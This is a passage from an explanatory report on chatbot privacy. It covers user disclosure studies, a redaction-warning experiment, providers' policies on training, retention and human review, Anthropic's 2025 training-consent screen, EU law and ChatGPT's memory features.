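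Another explanation, from Vecchione and colleagues, is that people may understand the risk and dislike it but have no better option. Their participants described waiting lists, lack of insurance and the cost of therapy. One had tried an online therapy company but could not afford even its reduced rate. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, likewise found in a national poll that the cost of care and difficulty getting it led many people, particularly younger ones, to ask AI about health.

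Knowing more did not reliably make Vecchione and colleagues' participants more cautious. Some set limits or stopped using the chatbot, but others knew that their data might be exposed and carried on because they needed the support. The researchers call this "constrained choice". The study recruited only people who already used chatbots every week, so it missed anyone whom privacy worries had kept away and cannot establish how often information puts people off.

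Ive and colleagues also connect their results to the paradox, but their experiment is a poor test of it. Participants answered questions about their pets, graduation ceremonies or morning routines, ten from a chatbot and ten on an online form. They gave the chatbot longer and more informative answers, and some of the people who seemed to know most about privacy were among the less guarded. But the researchers had promised to anonymise everything and store it locally, so participants could talk openly about these everyday topics and still be concerned about commercial chatbots.

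Users' lack of concern about training on their conversations seems real, since it was common even among people who had heard of the practice. It would be wrong to assume they feel the same about staff access, profiling or court orders, which fewer of them had considered. A better test would be to warn people just before they disclose something and give them an easy way to remove it, since those who did not mind would ignore the offer.

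### Warnings and redaction tools

In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues called for "nudging mechanisms" to help users moderate what they disclose, and several teams have built such tools. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe three. Casper replaces names and other identifiers with placeholders and warns about sensitive topics. CLEAR summarises the relevant privacy policy and uses a language model to explain what could go wrong. Rescriber offers to delete a personal detail or replace it with something vaguer. When people tried Rescriber with ChatGPT, they tended to delete details the task did not need and generalise those that gave useful context.

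Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested their tool with the ten students between March and June 2025. Each student completed two sessions, one to four days apart, using an imitation of ChatGPT connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tasks included summarising text, searching a housing contract or car lease and drafting emails. The researchers had planted personal details in the documents. They asked the students to think aloud but did not tell them the study was about privacy.

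The first session had no warnings. In the second, a panel appeared when a student pressed send, before the message left the browser. The panel listed any names of people, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth and US social security numbers in the message. For each item, the student could substitute a label such as "[SSN]", insert a fake value or, for addresses and birth dates, keep only a general part. The panel also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

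Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the planted details. One removed a few at first and later stopped, and another barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings. With the panel, eight disguised at least some of the flagged details, including three who disguised all of them. Four began removing details by hand before sending their messages. Four opted out of training, and a fifth intended to but decided to keep sharing after reading the description of the setting.

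These results favour the view that people often disclose details because they are concentrating on the task. One student said he wouldn't normally anonymise anything but did so because the panel made it easy. The evidence is limited, though, because ten computer science students are a small and unusual group, and the details were not really theirs. The session with the panel always came second, so practice could account for part of the change. The students could also tell from the panel what the researchers were interested in, and they knew their screens were being recorded.

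The panel may also have given some students false confidence. The researchers designed it to ignore certain details, including health and financial ones, to see whether students would look for these themselves, and only one did. Four others noticed details such as a bank account number, or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing. Another student stopped disguising details after opting out of training and turning off memory, although neither setting stops a provider from storing a message.

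The study did not measure how much redaction harms the chatbot's answers, so the evidence comes from the students' comments. One student was pleased that removing details from a lease did not seem to affect the answer. Redaction caused problems when the chatbot had to tell people or places apart. The tool replaced every name with the same fake name, which made an exchange between several people confusing, and shortening addresses in the same area could make them identical. Users also had to change the fake names back in the finished text. In Malki and colleagues' survey, six people complained that vaguer prompts produced less relevant answers.

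The letter to Calderbrook Freight does not need the firm's name or the missed mortgage payments. A panel with the students' six categories would not prompt the user to remove these details or make her diagnosis less specific, because her message contains no person's name, address, phone number or date of birth.

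## What providers' privacy policies tell users

Providers seldom explain their data practices when a user is about to send a message. Most of the information is in privacy policies, help pages and settings menus, and users have to piece it together. Two studies have each done this for several companies, and their results can be checked against what the providers publish now.

### Six companies' policies and California law

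*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy documents for six chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies they found at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They collected 28 documents in total, including six from OpenAI: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of questions and answers.

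They then labeled passages in the documents so that the companies' texts could be compared. Most of the labels came from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which all six companies must follow when they serve Californians. The act requires a company to publish the categories of personal information it has collected in the past year, along with the information's sources, its purposes and the third parties who receive it. It also gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive data. King and colleagues added some labels from European law and created new ones for practices that neither law describes, such as training on chats. A second member of the team reviewed each person's labels, though the study includes no measure of how often they agreed.

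King and colleagues' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training. The paper's table lists the default for Amazon's Nova as "not specified". For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in Nova's chat window, where the company reserved the right to review and keep content to improve its services, "including AI models".

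The study's text and tables are inconsistent in other places too. The text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, while the table lists an opt-out for Google. Google's October 2026 notice describes one, a setting called "Keep activity". The text also lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files, but the table entry is "not specified". OpenAI now states that it may use images and files for training, depending on the user's settings. The training setting therefore appears to cover a neurologist's letter uploaded to ChatGPT as well as the user's questions about it.

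When a company writes that it "may" train on something, King and colleagues sometimes conclude that it does, unless the company has explicitly ruled this out. That is reasonable for chats in general, since most of the companies confirm that they train on them. It is riskier for a particular kind of content, because a company could reserve the right to use all chats and still discard those about health.

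The study lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but OpenAI's and Meta's practices are quite different. OpenAI keeps a regular chat until the user deletes it, which suits users who want a history. Meta gave no period and said it would keep information for as long as its products, legal obligations or interests required. King and colleagues also write that all six companies seem to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety and quality checks. This is hard to reconcile with the fixed periods that Google and Anthropic publish for such data, although both reserve the right to keep some of it longer for legal or security reasons.

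### Sensitive details and missing information

The CCPA's list of sensitive information includes health information and "specific financial account information". It covers a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis but probably not two missed mortgage payments, so California makes much the same distinction as the EU.

Of the six companies, only Microsoft told users in these documents that it removed particular kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, addresses, phone numbers and "sensitive personal data". Anthropic has since promised to use tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a help article current in August 2026. Neither company gives an error rate with its promise.

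Filtering also leaves the context of a disclosure in place. King and colleagues give the example of a chat that reveals both that a person has HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs. If a filter removed "Calderbrook Freight" from the letter about medical leave, the text would still describe someone with multiple sclerosis who starts treatment in March and is behind on her mortgage.

None of the companies' documents explained how chat histories and memories were stored, or when a chat was separated from the user's identity. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they de-identified personal data before training on it. Microsoft and Meta said they might also train on users' activity in their other products, such as Bing searches or Facebook posts. The researchers found it hard to tell where one product's data ended and another's began.

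### Five chatbots and what they disclose

Christakis's February 2026 comparison also draws on terms of use and product announcements, and it covers training, human review, advertising and data sharing with other companies. Where a provider's documents were unclear, Christakis recorded this as a finding rather than guessing.

Users give up more by opting out of training with some services than with others. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep their chat history. In Gemini, the "Keep activity" setting controls both, so a user who turns it off to avoid training also stops the service from saving future chats, which someone revising a difficult letter over several days would need. According to Google, the setting still worked this way in October 2026, and turning it off also made some connected apps unavailable. xAI (2025) stated in its consumer FAQs that people who use Grok without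 logging in cannot opt out in some regions outside the EU and UK.

The table covers the five services that can be checked against their providers' own pages. It draws on OpenAI's and Google's help pages, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and articles on storage and sensitive data, xAI's FAQs, and Microsoft's privacy FAQ for Copilot. Each date shows when the information was current, and entries dated February 2026 come from Christakis.

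| Service | Trains on chats by default | Time to erase a deleted chat | How long reviewed chats are kept | Who may read chats | Effect of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes (Aug 2026) | 30 days, with exceptions (Nov 2026) | No separate period given (Oct 2026) | Authorised staff and contractors (Oct 2026) | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out (Aug 2026) |
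| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on (Oct 2026) | No deadline in the Gemini notice (Oct 2026) | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them (Oct 2026) | Staff and contractors, for a subset of chats (Oct 2026) | Feedback lets Google use the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off (Oct 2026) |
| Claude | Yes (Feb 2026) | 30 days, with exceptions (July 2026) | No general period; up to 2 years for chats flagged as violations (July 2026) | A small number of staff (Aug 2026) | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it (June 2026) |
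| Grok | Yes (Feb 2026) | 30 days, with exceptions (May 2025) | No separate period given (Feb 2026) | A limited number of authorised staff (May 2025) | xAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out (Feb 2026) |
| Copilot | Yes, except in some countries (Dec 2025) | No deadline given (Dec 2025) | No separate period given (Dec 2025) | Trained reviewers and outside research organisations (Dec 2025) | Not stated (Dec 2025) |

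DeepSeek has no row because Christakis could not establish enough about it. Its policy mentioned a right to opt out of training but did not clearly describe the setting or state how long DeepSeek keeps reviewed chats. The best information on Meta AI and Nova is still King and colleagues' from May 2025.

The last column shows a wider problem than Christakis reported. Christakis counted at least two companies, OpenAI and xAI, where clicking a rating button overrides an opt-out. Google's notice describes something similar, and Google may collect 24 hours of chats with the feedback, not just the answer the user rated. If a user with "Keep activity" off drafts a letter to HR at noon and sends feedback about a recipe that evening, Google may collect the letter too. Anthropic also lists training among its uses of feedback, but does not say in that article whether turning off the training setting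 prevents it.

### Where users would find this

Each service has a training switch in its settings, but the label does not always make clear what the switch does. ChatGPT's is labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and Grok's "Improve the model". Another label, "Keep activity", sounds as if it controls history rather than training. Anthropic also shows new users the training choice when they sign up, and has a separate consent screen for existing users.

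Users have to read the help pages to learn what the rating buttons do. Christakis found that xAI's exception for feedback appeared on a help page and not on the screen where users opt out. Google explains its three-year retention of reviewed chats in the Gemini notice in its help centre, and Anthropic explains how long it keeps flagged chats in a help article. By contrast, Amazon told users more about AI training in the chat window than in its privacy policy in 2025.

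Grok users must also know which terms apply to them. xAI's terms cover the separate app and website, while X's own terms cover Grok on the social network. Christakis notes that X revised its terms in January 2026 to claim a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose", which seems to conflict with the training switch in X's privacy settings.

A user who read only the main privacy policy would therefore miss some of the most important facts. King and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of the California law, under which policies are supposed to be comprehensive. They concede that help pages are often easier to read, and they don't want longer policies. They suggest that companies put the essential facts in the policy and repeat them wherever users are likely to look.

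Help pages can also change without much notice. King and colleagues write that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents. OpenAI's help pages show only how many days ago the company updated them, so users can't easily tell what a page contained on a particular day. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists dated changes to the policy, but not changes to individual help articles.

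### Human review

Users have less control over human review than over training. Turning off "Keep activity" stops reviewers from reading a user's future Gemini chats to improve the service, but Google may still have people read those chats, and temporary chats, for safety. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review of Copilot chats, saying it needs to investigate suspected violations of its rules. Microsoft also works with outside research organisations that examine conversation logs, for example to see how people search for extremist material.

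The companies say only that "some" chats or "a subset" are reviewed, so users cannot tell whether the odds are one in a hundred or one in a million. If Anthropic's safety system flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the system's score for up to seven.

Policies cannot show what reviewers see. King and colleagues cite a 2025 *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers who read chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from material the workers shared. This is stronger evidence than a policy, though it concerns only Meta.

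Christakis recommends that providers notify users, where feasible, when their conversations are sent to a reviewer, or give them a log of who has had access. Immediate notice could tip off someone under investigation for fraud, but that risk does not arise when a company picks an ordinary chat at random to check the quality of the answers. Companies could start by notifying users in those cases.

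### Advice not to enter confidential information

In the Gemini notice, Google asks people to keep confidential details out of their chats if they would object to a reviewer reading them or to the company using them to make its products better. Christakis praises this as the clearest warning among the five services because it tells users what human review means for them. Christakis calls it an interface warning, but the citation is to Gemini's Privacy Hub, a help page that users who go straight to the chat box may never open.

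Other companies now give similar advice. xAI asks users not to share "any personal or sensitive information" in their questions to Grok. Microsoft tells people not to share details such as their health status with Copilot if they would object to how the company uses the data. Anthropic's advice is milder, recommending that users be "thoughtful" about sharing medical records and bank details.

The objection to such warnings is that they make users responsible for a risk the company controls. Christakis cites the ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The taskforce concluded in 2024 that a company cannot pass its legal duties to users by stating in its terms that they are responsible for what they type. Google must therefore handle a diagnosis lawfully even if the user entered it despite the warning.

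Someone who followed xAI's advice exactly could not ask Grok about her own illness, debts or job. Christakis argues that providers cannot design a product to feel like a confidant and then rely on a warning to stop people confiding. The study's proposals include a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with stricter limits on access and reuse.

Still, a warning can help if it appears at the right time, as the panel in the students' experiment did. A warning on a help page cannot identify the details in a particular message, and users are most likely to find it after they have started worrying about what they wrote.

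### Why providers train on chats

OpenAI says training on users' content makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' particular problems. Google gives similar reasons and adds that chats can help it learn which model should handle a request. Microsoft says varied conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. When Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for longer if users allowed training, it said the change would help it develop models and improve safety.

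These reasons are plausible, because real chats show what people ask and where the answers fail, which a company could not learn from books or websites. But none of the companies says how much the chats improve its models, so users cannot weigh the benefit against the risk. The reasons also don't explain why a company needs a particular person's diagnosis. A model could learn to write a better letter about medical leave from a chat in which the illness and the employer had been changed.

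Anthropic's history suggests that training on consumer chats is useful but not essential. Until September 2025, the company did not train on them unless users opted in or gave feedback, yet Claude was one of the leading chatbots. The company then changed its policy, presumably because it expected the data to be useful.

King and colleagues call OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting an example of *guiltshaming*, a design that makes refusal feel selfish. They recommend that lawmakers require companies to ask users before training on their chats. Companies would probably get much less data, since most people don't change default settings. For the same reason, the number of people who leave training switched on today is weak evidence of how many would agree if asked.

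### Can a chat resurface in a later model's answers?

A later model could repeat the letter to a stranger only if it memorised the text during training and someone then gave it a prompt that brought the text out. The book experiments that Christakis describes show that both can happen with commercial models. Besides the results for Gemini 2.5, the researchers got Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel. They also extracted nearly all of a novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

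A model is less likely to reveal a private letter than a famous novel. Popular books are quoted all over the internet, and models memorise repeated text more readily. Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation considerably but does not eliminate it. Extracting a letter is also harder for an attacker who does not know how it begins, but Christakis cites other work on attacks that require no prior knowledge of the training data, including a 2023 study that extracted training data from ChatGPT. An attacker using these methods might find somebody's details by chance but would struggle to find a particular person's.

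According to Christakis's summary of the Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorised. Google also tried an attack that disrupts a model's normal responses until it produces unrelated text. When the attack worked, about 0.2% of the text was memorised, and much of that was standard code or web content. These results are reassuring, but they depend on Google's own detection methods and do not report on consumer chats separately. A more direct test would be to type unique invented sentences into chats with training switched on and check whether later models reproduce them.

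Providers also try to stop models from repeating what they have memorised. Microsoft uses tests and filters, and Anthropic told users in 2025 that it trained Claude not to reveal personal data from its training material even when asked. According to Christakis, no provider guarantees that a consumer chat will never resurface.

On 23 February 2026, Christakis also asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas from a chat could reach other users. Each began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training, using placeholders or keeping the best ideas out of the chat. DeepSeek's chatbot advised the user to assume that others could read anything they typed. As Christakis acknowledges, chatbots often get facts about themselves wrong, so the answers are poor evidence of how the companies train their models. They do show that a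 user who asks a chatbot for reassurance may get a mixed answer.

An idea could also resurface in entirely different words. This matters more to a researcher with an unpublished theory than to someone with multiple sclerosis, because the disease itself is well known and the danger comes from its being linked to her.

### The European duty to inform users

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell users, in clear and plain language, why it processes their data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights users have. If the data come directly from the user, as in a chat, the company must provide this information when it collects the data.

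Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to enforce these duties against ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company had not properly informed them. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month and restored it after adding clearer notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had breached its duty to inform users. It also cited an unreported data breach and a lack of age checks. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT used people's data and how they could object.

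OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. According to press reports, a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The regulator's decision is therefore best read as its own view of what OpenAI should have told people in ChatGPT's early months. The annulment did not change the GDPR, so companies that offer chatbots in Europe still have to give users the information it requires.

According to its Gemini help pages, for example, Google relies on its contract with the user as the legal basis for answering questions, on consent for certain features such as memory, and on "legitimate interests" for using chats to improve its models. Legitimate interests allows a company to use data without asking first, provided that people's rights and interests do not outweigh the company's. Users can object afterwards. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the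 GDPR relied on this basis for collecting data.

The GDPR requires a further justification, such as explicit consent, for processing health data. Google's list of legal bases for Gemini has no separate entry for health details, so a European user who types in a diagnosis cannot tell from the list which justification Google would rely on to train a model on it.

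## Anthropic's 2025 request to train on conversations

Most of what providers publish about training is on pages that users have to look for. In August 2025, Anthropic asked existing Claude users directly whether it could train on their conversations, and they eventually had to answer to keep using the service. People disagree about how fairly the company asked.

### The earlier rule

In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' prompts or Claude's answers unless its safety systems had flagged the conversation, the user had reported it (for example with a rating button), or the user had explicitly opted in to training.

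Chats stayed in the user's visible history until the user deleted them, according to Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent*. The company kept some material for much longer than it does today. It kept feedback for ten years, according to the July 2024 version of its *How long do you store personal data?*

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic set out the new rule on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. It applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, the company's programming tool, when used through those accounts. Business, government and education accounts remained under separate terms, as did companies using Claude through the API.

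Anthropic initially gave existing users until 28 September to decide, as MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), and later extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

The user's answer also determined how long Anthropic could keep their chats. If the user allowed training, the company could keep new and resumed chats for five years. If the user refused, the "existing 30-day data retention period" continued. Users could not allow training without also accepting the five-year period.

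In October 2025, Anthropic wrote on its help page that it would keep the chats of users who refused training in back-end storage for up to 30 days. Users could still open much older chats, and Anthropic did not explain how this fitted with the 30-day limit. By July 2026 it had removed that passage, and the page now mentions 30 days only as the time it takes to erase a chat after the user deletes it. A user who refuses training and never deletes anything should therefore assume that the chats are still stored.

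### The screen

Existing users saw a pop-up window titled, in large letters, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". The text underneath included the date the new terms would take effect and the sentence "You can accept the updated terms today." A big black "Accept" button was at the bottom, according to Field (2025), in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

Anthropic asked users in smaller print to "allow the use of your chats and coding sessions" to train and improve its models. The switch beside this request was already on. MacRumors reports that it was labeled "You can help improve Claude". A "Not now" button let users postpone the decision until the deadline.

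Clicking "Accept" therefore both accepted the new terms, which everyone had to do to keep using Claude, and submitted the switch's current setting. A user who wanted to refuse training had to turn the switch off before clicking "Accept".

### Opting in, or training by default

Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice to allow" training and told users what they would achieve "by participating". Except for feedback and flagged material, its *Model Training Notice*, current in November 2026, still lists chats as a training source only where the user has "opted into" this use. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a Stanford CIS article about the work of Jennifer King and colleagues, describes the same change as training "by default, unless you opt out".

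Both descriptions have some basis. Anthropic can point out that no existing user's ordinary chats became available for training until that user submitted a screen that mentioned training. The Stanford description is about users who accept the screen as it appears, and their chats do become available.

"Opted in" still poorly describes someone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch. The policy-tracking service ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's own privacy policy under which it may train on chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, also concluded from the revised policy that the system is opt-out. But the Stanford article goes too far in calling the change "quiet", since Anthropic emailed users about it and showed them the pop-up.

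### Whether the design steered users

The Decoder, a technology news site, called the pop-up a *dark pattern* (a design that manipulates people into a choice) because the black button was prominent and the switch was small, already on and easy to miss. Loizos (2025) made a similar criticism in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Field warned that many users might press "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

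The notice's title may have done as much harm as its button. People often see notices about updated terms and know they can't negotiate them, so they have little reason to read one closely. This notice contained a choice, but the title gave no hint of it. Many recipients had also joined Claude when Anthropic did not train on ordinary chats, so they had no reason to look for a switch that turned training off.

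The screen has a reasonable defence. The request was in plain language and on the same page as the button, whereas many companies put such settings several menus away. Users had almost six weeks to decide. They could refuse without losing their chat history, unlike with Gemini, and could change their answer at any time. Anthropic also left old chats out of training unless the user resumed them, and did not treat people who stopped using Claude without answering as having agreed.

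These points show that an attentive user could refuse easily, but not that most users were attentive. Anthropic could have offered two equal buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", with neither selected in advance. This would have been no harder for attentive users, but Anthropic would presumably have received fewer conversations to train on.

### Experiments on defaults and buttons

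Researchers have tested designs like these, though mostly on marketing sign-ups and cookie notices. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had taken an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. About half ended up on the contact list when they had to tick a box to join it, compared with nearly all when they had to tick a box to stay off it. The wording of the two boxes also differed, but in a second experiment the wording and the default each had an effect.

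*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, although the results varied widely. That is a large effect for a change that leaves every option open. The effect tended to be stronger when people took the default as a recommendation. Claude users may well have taken the default that way, because Anthropic presents itself as a company concerned with safety.

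For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different cookie notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance strongly affected visitors' choices. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from other companies if nothing were selected in advance. Many visitors ignored the notices, but Claude's users could not ignore Anthropic's request after the deadline.

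*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 40 people in which removing the opt-out button from a consent notice's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

The evidence that button prominence alone affects choices is weaker. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) tested prominence separately from defaults in two online experiments. In the first, most people agreed to everything regardless of the design. The second reversed the designs to favour privacy. More people refused when refusal was the default, but making the refusal button more prominent had no clear effect.

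If these results carry over to Claude, the critics were right to object to the switch being on by default but overestimated the effect of the large black button. People may read a one-off question about their private conversations more carefully than a cookie notice. Anthropic could settle this by showing some new users the switch in the off position and publishing how many in each group allowed training. Its announcement and help pages do not give the share of existing users who left the switch on.

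### Planet49 and the pre-ticked box

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar design in 2019. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place cookies that tracked entrants' browsing for advertising. A federation of German consumer organisations sued.

The court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. Someone who leaves the tick in place may have agreed, or may not have read the text or noticed the box, and a company has no objective way to tell which. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough to show consent to the cookies.

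Both parts of the reasoning apply to Claude's pop-up. A switch already set to on is like a pre-ticked box, and pressing "Accept" to keep using a chatbot is much like pressing a button to enter a lottery. If Anthropic relied on consent to train on Europeans' chats, the pop-up would probably fail the test.

Planet49 needed users' consent because EU law requires it for advertising cookies. But consent is only one of six legal bases on which the GDPR allows a company to process ordinary personal data. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed "legitimate interests" as the basis for training on prompts and answers, and Wheeler found the same term in the 2025 revision. A company that relies on this basis does not need users' consent, but it must let them object. The switch then serves as a way to object, and having it on by default does not make the training unlawful under *Planet49*.

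The design could still count against Anthropic under the GDPR, which requires companies to treat people's data fairly and transparently. When regulators weigh a company's interests against those of its users, they consider what the users could reasonably expect. Someone who joined in 2024 could reasonably expect that an ordinary chat would not be used for training, and skimming a notice might not have changed that expectation.

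Training on health details is harder for Anthropic to justify, because the GDPR sets an extra condition for using them, such as explicit consent, and users would not meet it by leaving a switch on. In a 2023 case about Meta, the same court held that this stricter rule covers a whole set of data if the set includes even one sensitive item that the company cannot separate from the rest at collection. Anthropic filters sensitive data from chats before training, but it is unclear whether filtering after collection would satisfy the court.

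### What each control does now

The training switch is one of several things that affect how Anthropic handles a conversation. The table combines information from Anthropic's help pages as they stood between July and November 2026.

| Action | How long Anthropic keeps the text | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves training on | Up to 5 years in its training systems, de-identified | Yes |
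| The user turns training off | In the history until the user deletes the chat | Not in future training runs |
| The user deletes a chat | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions | Not in future training runs |
| The user opens an incognito chat | 30 days by default | No |
| The user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up to 5 years, for the whole conversation | Possible |
| A safety system flags the chat as a violation | Up to 2 years (7 for the system's score) | Possible, for safety models and research |

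The last two rows apply even to people who have turned training off. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the user's permission, a safety flag and a feedback click as grounds for using a chat, any one of which is enough. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other chats. It also unlinks flagged text but can link it back to the user to enforce its rules, as PPC Land points out in *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

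An incognito chat is the safest of these options for a single sensitive question, but the user has to choose it before typing. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that such a chat also stays out of Claude's memory and that nobody can reopen it once it is closed. The company reserves the right "in all cases" to keep chats for longer to deal with violations, presumably including incognito chats.

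Whether Anthropic may train on a document also depends on how the document reaches Claude. Anthropic does not train on the raw file when Claude reads a payslip through a connected Google Drive, but it may train on a payslip that the user copies into the chat. It could probably also train on Claude's summary of the payslip from Drive, because the summary is part of the conversation.

Anthropic has revised its documents several times since 2025 without withdrawing the choice. The privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 mainly added sections on identity checks, connected apps and research studies. A storage rule that Anthropic introduced for organisations in June 2026 did not affect consumer plans. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "will retain your data for up to 5 years", but by July 2026 it had narrowed this to data that it "may" keep in de-identified form in its training systems.

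The five-year limit may also not be firm, because Anthropic's training notice gives no fixed period for keeping training material. Anthropic bases the period on factors such as how long the resulting models stay in service, and says it may use the same material again for newer models.

### Changing the setting a year later

Suppose the woman who wrote to Calderbrook Freight already had a Claude account in 2025. On 1 October that year she pressed "Accept" without reading the screen. She drafted her letter with Claude in January 2026 and gave the result a thumbs-up. On 1 October 2026 she found the switch and turned it off.

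Anthropic's new rule did not apply to older chats unless the user resumed them. A question about her mortgage from the spring of 2025, for example, was not covered if she never returned to that conversation. But if she had described numbness in her hands in June 2025 and reopened the chat in November to ask one more question, it became a resumed chat. The data that Anthropic may use from such chats includes "the entire related conversation", so the symptoms she described under the old rule appear to have become available along with her new question.

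Turning the switch off keeps her resumed chat out of any training run that starts afterwards. Anthropic explains in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that her data stays in runs that have already started and in finished models. At least ten months passed between her question in November and her change of mind. The help pages do not give the dates of training runs, so she cannot find out whether one began in that time. If one did, neither the switch nor the delete button can remove what the model learned from her chat.

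A user who turns off the training switch still has to delete her chats to remove them from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but it does not explain on the same page what happens to a de-identified copy already in its training systems. To keep this promise, it must be able to match that copy to the deleted chat.

Her thumbs-up left the letter less well protected, because it created another copy that Anthropic may keep until January 2031 and use for training, whatever she does with the switch. She could ask the company to erase every copy. Under the GDPR it would normally have to reply within a month, but Anthropic warns that rights over training data are limited and that it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason.

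## ChatGPT's memory of its users

ChatGPT's memory stores facts about a user and affects that user's later conversations, whereas training on chats affects later models, which everyone uses. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024 and has since twice changed how it works. Most of the evidence concerns the original version, because users could export its entries with their data and give them to researchers.

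### From a remark to a stored fact

In the original version, the model can save a fact while it writes a reply. If the woman who wrote to Calderbrook Freight had used ChatGPT, the model could have sent a note such as "User has multiple sclerosis and starts treatment in March" to an internal tool called "bio" while drafting her letter. The tool would have added the note to a list that OpenAI stores separately from the chat, and a "Memory updated" message might have appeared on her screen.

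In a new chat, ChatGPT can add notes from this list to the text the model receives with her question. If she asks where to go on holiday in July, the model may suggest somewhere cool, since heat can worsen the symptoms of multiple sclerosis. This suggestion would be helpful if she were alone, but awkward if she were planning a trip with a colleague who could see the screen.

OpenAI says ChatGPT may also add remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, to web searches to make them more useful. The company that runs the search engine could then receive those details.

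### Saved memories, chat history and dreaming

When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory, it told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself" (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). OpenAI calls the resulting notes *saved memories*, and each one stays in a list until someone deletes it.

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the saved list. The information it draws from them has no fixed wording and can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* later described this feature as the first version of "dreaming", the company's name for a background process that goes through a user's chats and works out what to remember.

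In June 2026 OpenAI began introducing a more capable version of dreaming, a process that combines information from many conversations into a summary and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Paying users in the United States received the new version first, and OpenAI planned to add free users over the following weeks. By September it was the default, according to Zaman and Hoque, although users could switch back to saved memories.

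The change could matter for health details because dreaming can connect several conversations, whereas a saved memory usually starts with something in one. If the woman had asked about numb hands in one chat and about a neurologist's waiting list in another, dreaming could in principle record a suspected illness that she had never named. OpenAI's examples are about cameras, travel and restaurants, so they don't show how dreaming handles such a case.

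### What users can see, edit and delete

People who use saved memories can read the list entry by entry. The newer version of memory shows a summary, which users can correct by typing into it. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. A "Sources" label under some answers shows which chats, files or connected emails contributed to them, but it may also be incomplete.

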